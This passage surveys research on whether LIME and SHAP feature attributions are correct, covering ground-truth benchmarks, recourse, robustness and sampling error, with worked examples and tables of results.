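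Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied which restrictions make an explanation useful. They start with a class of functions that the model might belong to and narrow it to those that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if keeping only the functions that also share that explanation makes the class less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which captures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1.

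By this definition, SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at a point depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one input value with it. A deep enough tree can match any labels on a finite sample using tiny rectangles that avoid all the points sharing an input value, so fixing the SHAP values doesn't rule out any labeling of the sample. The same holds for sums of one-input terms when each term is a deep tree, even though SHAP recovers every term's contribution at the point exactly. For trees of limited depth, SHAP becomes informative once the sample is large enough.

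Gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions, because a function can have any slope at one point and behave differently right beside it. Limiting the size of the slope alone doesn't change this. Gradients become informative when we also limit how fast the slope can change, which is the restriction K imposed above.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex functions one point at a time is bound to fail. Their definition of an informative explanation concerns what we can learn from it about the whole function, but a recourse question is narrower. The gradient of g at x = 1 is correct and useful for a small change even if it would be uninformative by their definition. An explanation that meets their definition also may not help with recourse. Their proof for shallow trees uses the fact that we can learn the average prediction from SHAP values, but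 that average doesn't show whether raising an input would raise the output. Training algorithms would also produce only some of the possible deep trees from real data, so the negative result may overstate the problem for trained models.

They also propose a remedy for people who receive an explanation but can't run the model, such as loan applicants. The provider would report the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how much the gradient changes within it. For g at x = 1, the provider could report a slope of −1 that changes by at most 1.71 per unit of x anywhere in the data range. The applicant could then work out that lowering x by up to 0.58 keeps raising the output. The guarantee depends on the provider's honesty and knowledge of the model.

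### Advice on which way to change an input

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no single attribution method can be robust and also always provide recourse by pointing to a useful change. A robust method's scores change little when the explained point moves slightly. Their counterexamples include LIME, which the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover, as well as SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

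Suppose a model approves anyone with x at or below −1 or at or above 1, and applicants can change x by at most 1.2. Someone at −0.5 can be approved only by lowering x, so the score there must be negative, while someone at 0.5 can be approved only by raising it, so the score there must be positive. If the score changes continuously between them, it is zero somewhere and gives the applicant at that point no direction, although everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 has at least one way to be approved. The score therefore has to jump to give all of them a direction. Stability, which Agarwal and colleagues count in favour of their version of LIME, is thus not always desirable in recourse.

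Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting an explanation contain several attributions, so that the applicant in the middle could see both routes. They also identify classes of continuous functions for which recourse is possible under certain conditions.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) adapts SHAP to recourse by replacing the background data with counterfactuals, points where the model gives the outcome the user wants. It still adds a direction for each input, because Shapley values alone do not show whether to raise or lower it. The direction is +1 if the input's value is below its average across the counterfactuals and −1 if it is above.

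Suppose a user at x = 1 wants an output above 1.2, and the counterfactuals are all the points that give one. For f, these are the x values above 1.2, which average 1.6, so the direction is +1. For g, they are the x values between 0.09 and 0.74, which average 0.42, so the direction is −1. The SHAP values against these backgrounds are −0.6 for f and −0.26 for g. Both are negative because both outputs are below the target, so only the added directions distinguish the two functions.

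*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists three differences between SHAP and counterfactual explanations. SHAP divides up the model's numerical output, while a counterfactual concerns the final decision. SHAP values must add up to the output, a requirement counterfactuals don't have. SHAP also scores every input, whereas a single counterfactual shows which inputs to change without ranking them. The paper shows how to adjust all three so that a counterfactual version of SHAP is equivalent to a score computed from counterfactuals.

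Averaging the counterfactuals can hide the fact that opposite changes would both work. In the approval example, an applicant at x = 0 has counterfactuals equally far away on both sides. They average 0, so the direction is 0, even though either raising or lowering x by 1 would lead to approval.

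## Trained models whose true importances are known

A trained model is also a function, but researchers don't choose its formula, and they can usually tell little from its parameters about what each input contributes. To check LIME and SHAP on such a model, they need another source of correct scores. Some generate the training data from a formula they chose. Others train a kind of model whose structure shows each input's contribution, or add a feature to the data that a model must use to be accurate.

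A model trained on data generated from a formula may not learn that formula. Suppose someone trains a linear regression on outcomes equal to x₁x₂, with both inputs ranging from −1 to 3. The closest linear function is x₁ + x₂ − 1. At B, its SHAP values are 0.9 and −0.9, while those of the product are 0.495 and −1.305. A benchmark that treated the product's values as the truth would report an error of about 0.4 for each input, even though the SHAP values are exactly correct for the trained model.

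High accuracy makes this less likely but does not rule it out. If two inputs are nearly identical in the data, a model can rely on either and predict equally well. It is safer to compute the correct scores from the trained model itself.

### XAI-Bench

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a library that draws inputs from a known distribution, often a multivariate normal with the same correlation between every pair. The library computes labels from a formula, such as a weighted sum or a sum of curves, and trains a model on them. It then calculates the correct scores from the model and the input distribution. Because the distribution is known, these scores include the conditional Shapley values, which one can only estimate for real data.

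The library has five measures:

- GT-Shapley is the correlation between a method's scores and the model's true Shapley values.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores and the change in the expected output when one input becomes unknown.
- Monotonicity adds inputs in order of their scores and checks whether the changes in the output follow the same order.
- ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the highest-scored inputs, trains the model again and records the loss of performance.
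- Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in the output when noise disturbs the inputs, so lower is better.

In one test, Liu and colleagues imitated a dataset of wine ratings. They drew 11 inputs with the same correlations as the real data, took labels from the most similar real wines, and trained a decision tree. The table includes MAPLE, which explains a case by fitting a linear model to the training cases that a forest of trees treats as similar to it.

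| Measure | Random scores | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Shapley | 0.004 | 0.825 | 0.945 | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| Faithfulness | −0.007 | 0.534 | 0.528 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| Monotonicity | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.547 | 0.520 |
| ROAR | 0.698 | 0.780 | 0.549 | 0.738 | 0.818 |
| Infidelity | 0.353 | 0.234 | 0.212 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

Conditional SHAP ranks first on GT-Shapley but does worse than random scores on ROAR. MAPLE ranks first on ROAR but is barely better than random on faithfulness. These results are compatible because ROAR tests which inputs a newly trained model would perform worse without, while faithfulness tests the existing model.

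The GT-Shapley result was almost inevitable, because conditional SHAP estimates the same conditional Shapley values that the measure uses as the truth. XAI-Bench also offers a version that treats the known and unknown inputs as independent, which would favour marginal SHAP. LIME's correlation of 0.745 is more informative, because LIME is not designed to estimate Shapley values. But correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores, so LIME's scores could still be the wrong size.

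Monotonicity hardly separates any method from random scores. Its definition is also unclear, because in the paper's description a method scores better when changes shrink as weaker inputs are added, but the formula counts changes that grow.

Correlation between inputs lowered faithfulness in most tests. For a neural network trained on linear data with independent inputs, most methods scored above 0.9. When the correlation reached 0.99, LIME's score fell by as much as 90 per cent. Part of that fall comes from how faithfulness is measured. For f = x₁ at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.99, treating x₁ as unknown changes the expected output by only 0.01, because x₁ can still be estimated closely from x₂. The marginal SHAP value of x₁ is still 1, which correctly describes the function but is far from 0.01.

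### Additive models and MatchEffects

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) derived the true importances from the model's structure. Each model is a sum of terms, and each term uses one or more inputs. The correct explanation lists the terms and their values at the input being explained. LIME and SHAP give one score per input, so their scores don't match the model's terms one-to-one whenever a term combines inputs.

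MatchEffects, the algorithm that Carmichael and Scheirer designed for this, works in four steps:

1. It labels every term of the model, and every score in the explanation, with the inputs it involves.
2. It links a term to a score if they share an input.
3. It collects everything that is linked, directly or through other links, into one group.
4. Within each group, it compares the sum of the terms with the sum of the scores. If both sides of a group involve exactly the same sets of inputs, it compares them one by one instead.

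For the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, when every input is 1 and the averages are 0, SHAP gives each input a score of 1. MatchEffects puts x₁ in its own group and compares its effect, 1, with its score. It links the product term to x₂ and x₃, and compares that term's effect, 2, with the sum of their scores. Both pairs match, so it finds no error. Sivill and Flach's test would have marked the same scores for x₂ and x₃ as wrong.

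The comparison does not check how an explanation divides credit within a group, so scores of 5 for x₂ and −3 for x₃ would also pass. Overlapping terms can even merge all the inputs into one group, as in x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, which Carmichael and Scheirer give as an example of their random formulas. The comparison then checks only whether the scores add up to the output, which local accuracy guarantees for SHAP. To show when a match is uninformative, Carmichael and Scheirer also report how much the linked terms and scores overlap in their inputs. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the overlap is 1 in the first group and 1/2 in the second, for an average of 0.75. They kept only trained models with more than one group.

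Exact marginal SHAP values would have no error in this test. An input's Shapley value for a sum is the total of its Shapley values for the separate terms, and each term contributes only to the scores of the inputs it uses. The scores within a group therefore add up to the value of the group's terms minus their average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing, so the match would be exact. Any error they measured for SHAP must come from approximations in the computation, such as sampling subsets.

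LIME does not have this advantage. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each of its slopes by the value of the input, which works for linear terms but not for curved ones. For exp(x₁) + x₂ at (0, 1), both terms equal 1. The slope of the first term is also 1, but multiplying it by x₁ = 0 gives 0, so even perfect slopes would produce scores of 0 and 1. Cosine distance, their main measure, is 0 if two lists of scores are proportional, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Here it is 0.29. Writing the same function as (exp(x₁) − 1) + (x₂ + 1) changes the true scores to 0 and 2, and the distance falls to 0. The test result therefore depends partly on which term contains the constant, which the function itself does not determine.

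Carmichael and Scheirer first ran the methods on 2,000 random formulas, with inputs between −1 and 1. SHAP produced an explanation for 91 per cent of the formulas, conditional SHAP for 40 per cent and LIME for 39 per cent. LIME probably failed because it draws each input from a normal distribution, which puts about one in twelve values outside that range. For example, log(1 + x₁) is undefined when x₁ is below −1, as it would be in about 200 of LIME's 5,000 samples.

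Among the explanations that succeeded, disagreement with the truth grew with the number of inputs, the number of interactions and the number of inputs in each interaction. SHAP did best. LIME seemed to improve with more inputs only because it had failed on the more complicated formulas.

SHAP's error grows because its values become harder to compute; exact values would still have zero error. The default bandwidth is a likely cause of the growth in LIME's error. When the function is the product of two inputs that average 0, multiplying LIME's slopes by the input values and summing the results recovers 94 per cent of the product. With eight unused inputs added, this falls to 30 per cent.

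They then trained GAMs and neural networks built as sums of smaller networks on real data. The datasets covered Boston house prices, reoffending (COMPAS), home-equity credit (FICO) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the average cosine distance between the attributions and the true importances.

| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
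| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-zero errors confirm that the software computes what it should. SHAP's largest error is on the digits, whose 120 pixels have far too many subsets to evaluate. Partial dependence also recovers each term of a GAM up to a constant, so its error of 0.340 on the Boston GAM probably comes mostly from these constants.

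Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that conditional SHAP did worse than marginal SHAP. The result is less surprising given that their ground truth credits an input only for the terms that contain it, while conditional SHAP spreads credit to correlated inputs. In XAI-Bench, where the ground truth was conditional, conditional SHAP did better than marginal SHAP.

One input to the Boston network is a number calculated from the share of Black residents in each town. Relative to the spread of the input's true contributions, SHAP's error was 0.129 and LIME's was 3.04. LIME's scores captured little more than the average contribution, so someone auditing the network with LIME would not have seen how this input moved the predicted price.

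SHAP had low average errors, and even its worst explanation of the Boston GAM was close to the truth. The worst explanations from LIME, partial dependence and conditional SHAP each gave several terms the wrong sign.

In a later version, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) answered the title's question with a nuanced "no". They argued that a method that struggles with additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more interactions. This warning is reasonable for LIME but applies less to marginal SHAP, whose errors came from computation. MatchEffects could not test their prediction directly, because an ordinary network has no separate terms and all its inputs would form one group.

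### Log odds as the truth

A model that predicts probabilities can be additive in the log odds, the logarithm of a class's probability divided by the probability of all other outcomes. In logistic regression, the log odds are a constant plus each input multiplied by its coefficient. In naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class, each input adds the logarithm of how many times more likely its value is in one class than in the other. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) used each input's term as its true score and ran LIME and SHAP on the log odds.

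One of their examples shows how using the data's formula can mislead. They trained a logistic regression on logical AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The model's coefficient is 0.422 for each input, and its constant is 0.69. It gives class 1 a probability of at least 0.67 at all four points, including the three where AND is 0. At (1, 0), the model's true scores are 0.422 for the first input and 0 for the second. Under AND, however, the second input alone guarantees the output of 0, so a test based on the formula would wrongly credit the second input.

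One study ranked inputs by the size of their scores on 20 real datasets and measured the correlation between this ranking and the true one. It also included local permutation importance, the average change in the log odds when values from other rows replace one input.

| Average rank correlation | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
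| Naive Bayes | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had no good explanation for the success of permutation importance, which does not try to divide the prediction among the inputs. For a sum of one-input terms, replacing an input with values from other rows changes the output, on average, by the term's mean minus its value at the point, which is the exact SHAP value with the opposite sign. The test ignores signs, so permutation importance and SHAP should have tied if they used the same data, which makes the result more puzzling.

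For logistic regression on standardised numerical inputs, SHAP and permutation importance should also have correlated almost perfectly with the true importances, because each input averages zero and its centred contribution equals the coefficient times the value. On the Pima diabetes data, whose inputs are all numerical, the correlations were 0.856 for SHAP and 0.593 for permutation importance. The shortfall must come from how the experiment estimated or processed the scores, so the average correlations are weak evidence about which method is better in principle.

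With logistic regression, the ranking of the methods also changed with the scaling of the data. LIME scored higher than SHAP on standardised inputs (0.497 against 0.396), but SHAP scored higher when every input was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (0.397 against 0.150) or scaled by the median and quartiles (0.618 against 0.315). Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues did not explain why the ranking changed only with logistic regression.

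Rescaling an input can change its true importance when importance is measured as coefficient times value, because that product depends on where the input's zero lies. For 3x₁ + x₂ at A, the products are 0.3 and 1.9. If both inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coefficients become 12 and 4, the values 0.525 and 0.975, and the products 6.3 and 3.9. The more important input is now x₁ instead of x₂, although the function and the case are the same. Naive Bayes avoids this problem because shifting or stretching an input's scale leaves the ratio of its two likelihoods unchanged.

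The next table compares scores at A with three versions of the truth, using cosine similarity, which is 1 minus cosine distance.

| Truth | True scores | Marginal SHAP | Binned LIME | Unbinned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3, 1 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Coefficient × value, zero at the average | 0.3, 1.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Coefficient × value, zero at the minimum | 6.3, 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

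The results also depend on the location of the point. At (−1.9, 0.1), the true scores in the last row become 0.3 and 2.1, and the similarities drop to −0.12 for SHAP, −0.03 for binned LIME and 0.45 for unbinned LIME.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found similarly large differences between points in the same dataset, using the same model, with some explanations matching the truth closely and others not at all. Results also varied between datasets. For logistic regression, SHAP's average correlation ranged from −0.301 to 0.898 and LIME's from 0.048 to 0.811, and LIME's was higher on 11 of the 20 datasets. A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of any one prediction's explanation.

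### Planted features

Additive models are unlike the large networks that people most need explained. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) tested attribution methods on ordinary image networks by controlling what the networks could learn.

Planting a feature in the training data does not establish its true importance, because a network may ignore it. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier test in which the background of dog and bird photographs matched the label perfectly. A network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone or from the background alone, so nobody could know in advance which one an explanation should highlight.

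They first made the original features less predictive by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels are random, and nothing in the original photographs helps to predict them. They then altered the images that had the new positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. A network can do better than guessing only by using the alteration. With 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy without it is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

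The photographs showed pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. For the networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, about 70 per cent of the total, they measured how much of the attribution fell on the region the alteration could affect. They used the same region for unaltered images, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark to classify an image.

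The expected share was close to 100 per cent. SHAP averaged 69 per cent, the best of the five methods, which included LIME. A random map would have scored 40 per cent, because the region covered 40 per cent of the image on average. SHAP's results also depended strongly on the kind of alteration. In a separate test that varied how visible the alterations were, SHAP found obvious watermarks more easily than faint ones, although users need most help with the faint ones.

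The expected 100 per cent is somewhat too strict. An accurate network must use the planted feature, but other features can also affect its numerical output. Suppose the output is 5w + b, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b depends on the bird and is spread evenly between −2 and 2. The output always has the right sign because of w, but exact SHAP values would correctly give the bird an average of 16 per cent of the attribution. Training on random labels does little to make a network use the bird, so this effect probably explains only some of the missing 31 points.

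In another test, Zhou and colleagues raised r so that the original photographs became useful again. They applied the Shapley formula to the network's accuracy, treating the planted region and the rest of the image as two players. For a perfectly accurate network, the planted region should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70 per cent when r is 0.8. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its shares for other alterations did not. This result is consistent with the Shapley axioms, because SHAP divides the output for one image, while this calculation divides the accuracy over many, and the two need not agree.

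Zhou and colleagues also found that methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They think the network probably detects the watermark and predicts the negative class by default when there is none. Methods that perturb the image, such as LIME, can also hide an existing watermark more easily than create a missing one. Zhou and colleagues warn that such explanations may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

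### Correctness tests since 2025

Results in newer tests still depend on how true importance is defined. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, compared LIME and SHAP with their own method, ILLUME, on synthetic classifiers with known explanations. The researchers wrote these classifiers themselves, so no learned rule could differ from the intended one. The table shows each method's cosine similarity to the known scores.

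| Useful + unused inputs | LIME | SHAP | ILLUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 0.588 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.476 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.181 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.133 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.077 |

All three methods scored much lower with more inputs, and ILLUME's lead had almost disappeared by the last row. When 48 unused inputs were added to the 16 useful ones, SHAP's score hardly changed but LIME's roughly halved, as one would expect if its bandwidth widened.

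SHAP could have scored near zero even if it computed the right values. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, Riccardo Guidotti's framework, which is behind these classifiers, defines true importance in tabular data as the slope. Even perfect centred contributions can have an average similarity of about zero to the slopes, as in the Symbolic Pursuit test. LIME's scores are harder to explain this way if it ran without bins, because its coefficients are then meant to be slopes. The classifiers were probably also curved, although Piaggesi and colleagues call them linear. A logistic regression on the same inputs reproduced only 73 to 78 per cent of their decisions.

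The September 2026 test by Selbæk and Hammer rebuilds a model's predictions from its explanations. It uses the model's own output as the known answer, so it does not need a true score for each input. To check that the results did not come merely from smoothing the scores into curves, they applied the same smoothing directly to the model's predictions. The resulting curves did worse than those from every explanation method, so the scores did contain extra information.

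They also damaged explanations by known amounts to test whether the measures other researchers use to judge explanations detected the damage. Infidelity, one of the five measures in XAI-Bench, failed this test when they shuffled the explanation. Measures that reward simple or concentrated scores gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones. A method can therefore score best on such a measure without describing the model any better.

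When inputs are correlated, an explanation can rebuild a model's predictions without identifying which inputs the model uses. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model returns x₁, an explanation can give all the credit to x₁, all to x₂, or half to each. All three explanations rebuild every prediction perfectly, but only the first identifies the input the model uses.

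## An income classifier whose true importances are unknown

Most models that people want explained come with no formula or planted feature, so nobody can compute the correct scores. Researchers can still measure how much the scores change when one part of the calculation changes. Patel (2026) did this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* using UCI Adult, a common test dataset extracted from the 1994 US census. The task is to use 12 inputs, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

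### Replacing ages with age groups

Many data pipelines replace exact ages with age groups. Patel asked how much this changes LIME and SHAP explanations when the classifier stays the same.

Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on 32,561 people and then kept it fixed throughout the experiment. Before each case reached the forest, code replaced the person's age with the midpoint of an age bin. The six conditions used three, five or ten bins, either equally wide or holding equal numbers of people. With three equally wide bins, everyone under 41.3 was given the age 29.2.

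Patel explained the classifier's predictions for the same 120 people in every condition. Marginal Kernel SHAP used 1,500 sampled subsets and 40 rows of background data. LIME used 5,000 samples. Patel turned off LIME's own binning, which would have binned age even in the runs meant to use exact ages.

Both methods draw random samples, so their scores vary between otherwise identical runs. Patel therefore repeated every explanation with different seeds (the numbers that determine the random draws), three times for SHAP and five times for LIME. Each method's noise is the typical difference between two of these runs on exact ages. The table shows the typical change in the age score after binning, divided by that noise.

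| Age bins | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise | Predicted class flipped | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

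SHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in two. LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between reruns. The rankings of the inputs barely changed. The median rank correlation between the explanations before and after binning was never below 0.979, and the three highest-ranked inputs usually stayed the same.

A ratio in this table can be large even when the change is small. SHAP's noise was only 0.0004 in probability, so a ratio of 3.4 corresponds to a shift of about 0.1 percentage points. Few users would care about that shift, although it counts as large for half of the people under Patel's definition. With three equally wide bins, the typical shift was 2.2 percentage points, which could matter to someone comparing the effects of age and occupation.

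The ratios also depend on the number of samples. Random error shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many LIME samples would roughly double LIME's ratios and put four conditions above the noise instead of two. Patel also used 60,000 model outputs for each SHAP explanation (1,500 subsets with 40 rows each), against 5,000 for LIME. Twelve times as many samples would divide LIME's noise by about 3.5 and reduce the gap of 2.5 to 4.6 to between 0.7 and 1.3. With equal numbers of model outputs, the two methods might be about equally consistent.

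Ratios below 1 mean that a user who reran LIME with a new seed could not tell the effect of binning from chance. Binning may still have changed LIME's scores. Patel used the same seeds before and after binning, so those two runs shared their random samples, while the noise was measured between runs with different seeds.

SHAP scores can move when predictions hardly do, because an input can have a SHAP value even where it cannot change the output, as in the earlier example of the product x₁x₂. When both inputs average 1 and x₂ is 0, moving x₁ from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the output at 0 but changes the SHAP value of x₁ from −0.45 to −0.25. Similarly, age may make no difference to one person's prediction and still have a SHAP value that depends on how age affects other people's predictions.

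### Four sources of variation

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes three ways to test whether explanations are robust: changing the input, the model or the method's settings. In a result like Patel's, a difference between two scores may come from the function, the method's definition, its settings or random sampling. Each of these can change the score of x₁ in 3x₁ + x₂ at A.

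| Source | What changes | Score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Code rounds x₁ to the centre of its quartile bin first | SHAP goes from 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Definition | Unbinned LIME replaces SHAP | 0.3 becomes 3 |
| Settings | Binned LIME uses five bins instead of four | 2 becomes 0 |
| Random sampling | Binned LIME runs again with a new seed | 2, give or take 0.1 |

Two models that predict equally well may work differently, so a change of function can be hard to notice. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated labels that depended only on x₁, which had a correlation of 0.9 with x₂. A decision tree and a random forest both classified every case correctly. The importance measure built into such models gave x₁ all of the importance in the tree, but gave x₂ 39 per cent in the forest, so accurate explanations of the two models should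 differ.

Patel's binning also changes the function, even though the forest is frozen. Patel proved that Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same scores whether it explains the forest with the binning code in front or the forest alone, with the ages of the person and the background data already binned. With three equally wide bins, a 20-year-old gets the explanation of someone aged 29.2. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a new representation from that of a new input, which Patel names as its main limitation. The equivalence does not hold for LIME, which draws its samples using exact ages.

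Patel offers three possible reasons why SHAP moved more than LIME, without choosing between them. SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average, so they have to follow changes in the output, while LIME's slopes don't. LIME also fits one straight line across several age bins, which smooths out the steps. Finally, noise may have hidden a real effect on LIME.

The example in the table shows that noise isn't needed to explain the gap. Rounding x₁ turns the term 3x₁ into a staircase. With unlimited samples, SHAP's score for x₁ goes from 0.3 to 1.5, but unbinned LIME's slope only falls from 3 to 2.83, because its neighbourhood covers several steps. With a very narrow bandwidth, the neighbourhood would cover only the flat step around the point, and the slope would be 0. Patel proposes a similar test on the forest, narrowing the bandwidth to see whether the effect of binning appears.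 Until somebody runs it, LIME's small response is weak evidence that LIME is robust.

The study covers one input, one dataset and one kind of model. It measures only how much scores change, and a method that returned the same scores for everybody would have passed all of these tests, so the study cannot show whether SHAP or LIME described the forest correctly.

### Random error in Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP introduces error when it samples subsets instead of using them all. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, split this error into bias, which would remain after averaging many runs, and variance, which averaging would remove. Over 250 runs on a prediction from census data, nearly all of the error was variance. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

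Kernel SHAP's random error comes only from interactions between inputs. If the function is a sum of one-input terms, the regression fits the values v(S) perfectly, so the scores are exact once there are enough different subsets to determine them. Covert and Lee reduced the error by pairing every sampled subset with its complement, the inputs it leaves out. Within each pair, the effects of two-input interactions on the fitted coefficients cancel, so these interactions no longer cause error. On models for four datasets, the unpaired version needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired one to reach the same accuracy, and 9 times as many on average.

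Covert and Lee also showed how to attach a confidence interval to each score. They stop sampling once the largest standard deviation of any score is below a chosen share, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the variance falls at a known rate, the software can forecast how many samples this will take. If the standard deviation is 3 per cent of the gap after 1,000 samples, reaching 1 per cent will take about 9,000 in total.

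When there are few inputs, it is simpler to use every subset. Patel's 12 inputs have 4,096 subsets, less than three times the 1,500 sampled. Using all of them would have removed this source of noise.

It would not have removed the error from the background data. For 3x₁ + x₂, the SHAP value of x₁ depends on the background average of x₁. With 40 random rows, that average has a standard error of 0.18. Multiplying by the coefficient of 3 gives the SHAP value a standard error of 0.55, so at A, where the correct value is 0.3, the sign could easily be wrong. Yet Kernel SHAP uses all four subsets here, so every rerun with the same 40 rows gives the same number. Patel's reruns apparently kept the same rows too. If so, they understate how far the SHAP values could be from those computed with the full training data as background.

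### Random error in LIME and attempts to reduce it

LIME draws new samples every time it runs, which changes the slopes from unbinned LIME on curved functions but not on linear ones. For x₁² + x₂ at B, unbinned LIME gives x₁ a slope of 1.79, with a random error of about 0.04 at 5,000 samples. The true slope is 3.8, so the error that more samples cannot remove is about fifty times the random error.

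Users can sometimes see the variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of where LIME's uncertainty comes from, reports that Lee and colleagues saw LIME colour different patches of the same image from one run to the next. They combined several runs into one picture to average out the noise.

Other variants change the method itself. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many samples it needs for a stable choice of inputs. BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), puts an interval around each score, so a reader can see when two inputs are too close to rank. DLIME replaces the random samples with real training cases from the cluster nearest to the point, so it always returns the same answer. A fixed seed would also make ordinary LIME repeatable, but the scores would still contain random error, which repeated runs would no longer reveal.

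OptiLIME searches for a bandwidth that keeps the scores stable while the surrogate still fits well enough. A wide bandwidth steadies the scores but flattens the slopes of curved functions. None of these variants changes what LIME's coefficients measure. For example, S-LIME with default bins would still score x₁ and x₂ as tied in 3x₁ + x₂ at A, with high confidence.

### Scores at nearby points

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. To measure this, they search near a point x for the neighbour x′ that gives the largest value of

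(distance between the two explanations) / (distance between x and x′),

which is known as a local Lipschitz estimate. A high value means that a small step can change the explanation a lot.

They first compared LIME and SHAP on two classifiers with two inputs. Both methods gave steady scores for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network the scores varied considerably between neighbouring points. They then measured this variation at 200 test points in each of several public datasets, mostly with random forests, and also tested image classifiers. On handwritten digits, faint noise hardly changed the predicted probability but greatly changed some explanations, including LIME's. They concluded that methods that perturb the input are less stable than those that use gradients.

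Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the objection that a steep function should have changing explanations, and ask whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not. If the output changes by Δ between two points, SHAP's local accuracy requires the sum of the d attributions to change by Δ, so the distance between the explanations is at least |Δ|/√d. For the step function that jumps to 1 when x₁ passes 0.5, SHAP's score correctly changes by 1 between x₁ = 0.49 and 0.51, which is 50 times the change in x₁. The outputs of random forests consist entirely of such steps.

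Restricting the test to neighbours with the same prediction, as in the digit example, helps less than expected because contributions can change while the prediction stays the same. For 3x₁ + x₂ at A, raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.3 leaves the output at 2.2 but changes the centred contributions from 0.3 and 1.9 to 0.6 and 1.6.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola answer that the requirement depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon being modelled needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable. The second claim is doubtful, because smoothing an explanation makes an erratic model look dependable without making it a better guide to the phenomenon.

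A fairer test compares the change in the score with the change in what the score is meant to measure. SHAP passes on 3x₁ + x₂, where its ratio of score change to input change is 3, exactly matching the centred contributions. Binned LIME fails at bin edges, where the score of x₁ jumps by 4 while the output, the slope and the contribution hardly change. Random error can also inflate the ratio. If two binned LIME runs use different seeds at points 0.01 apart in the same bin, each score typically differs by 0.14, which already gives a ratio of 14.

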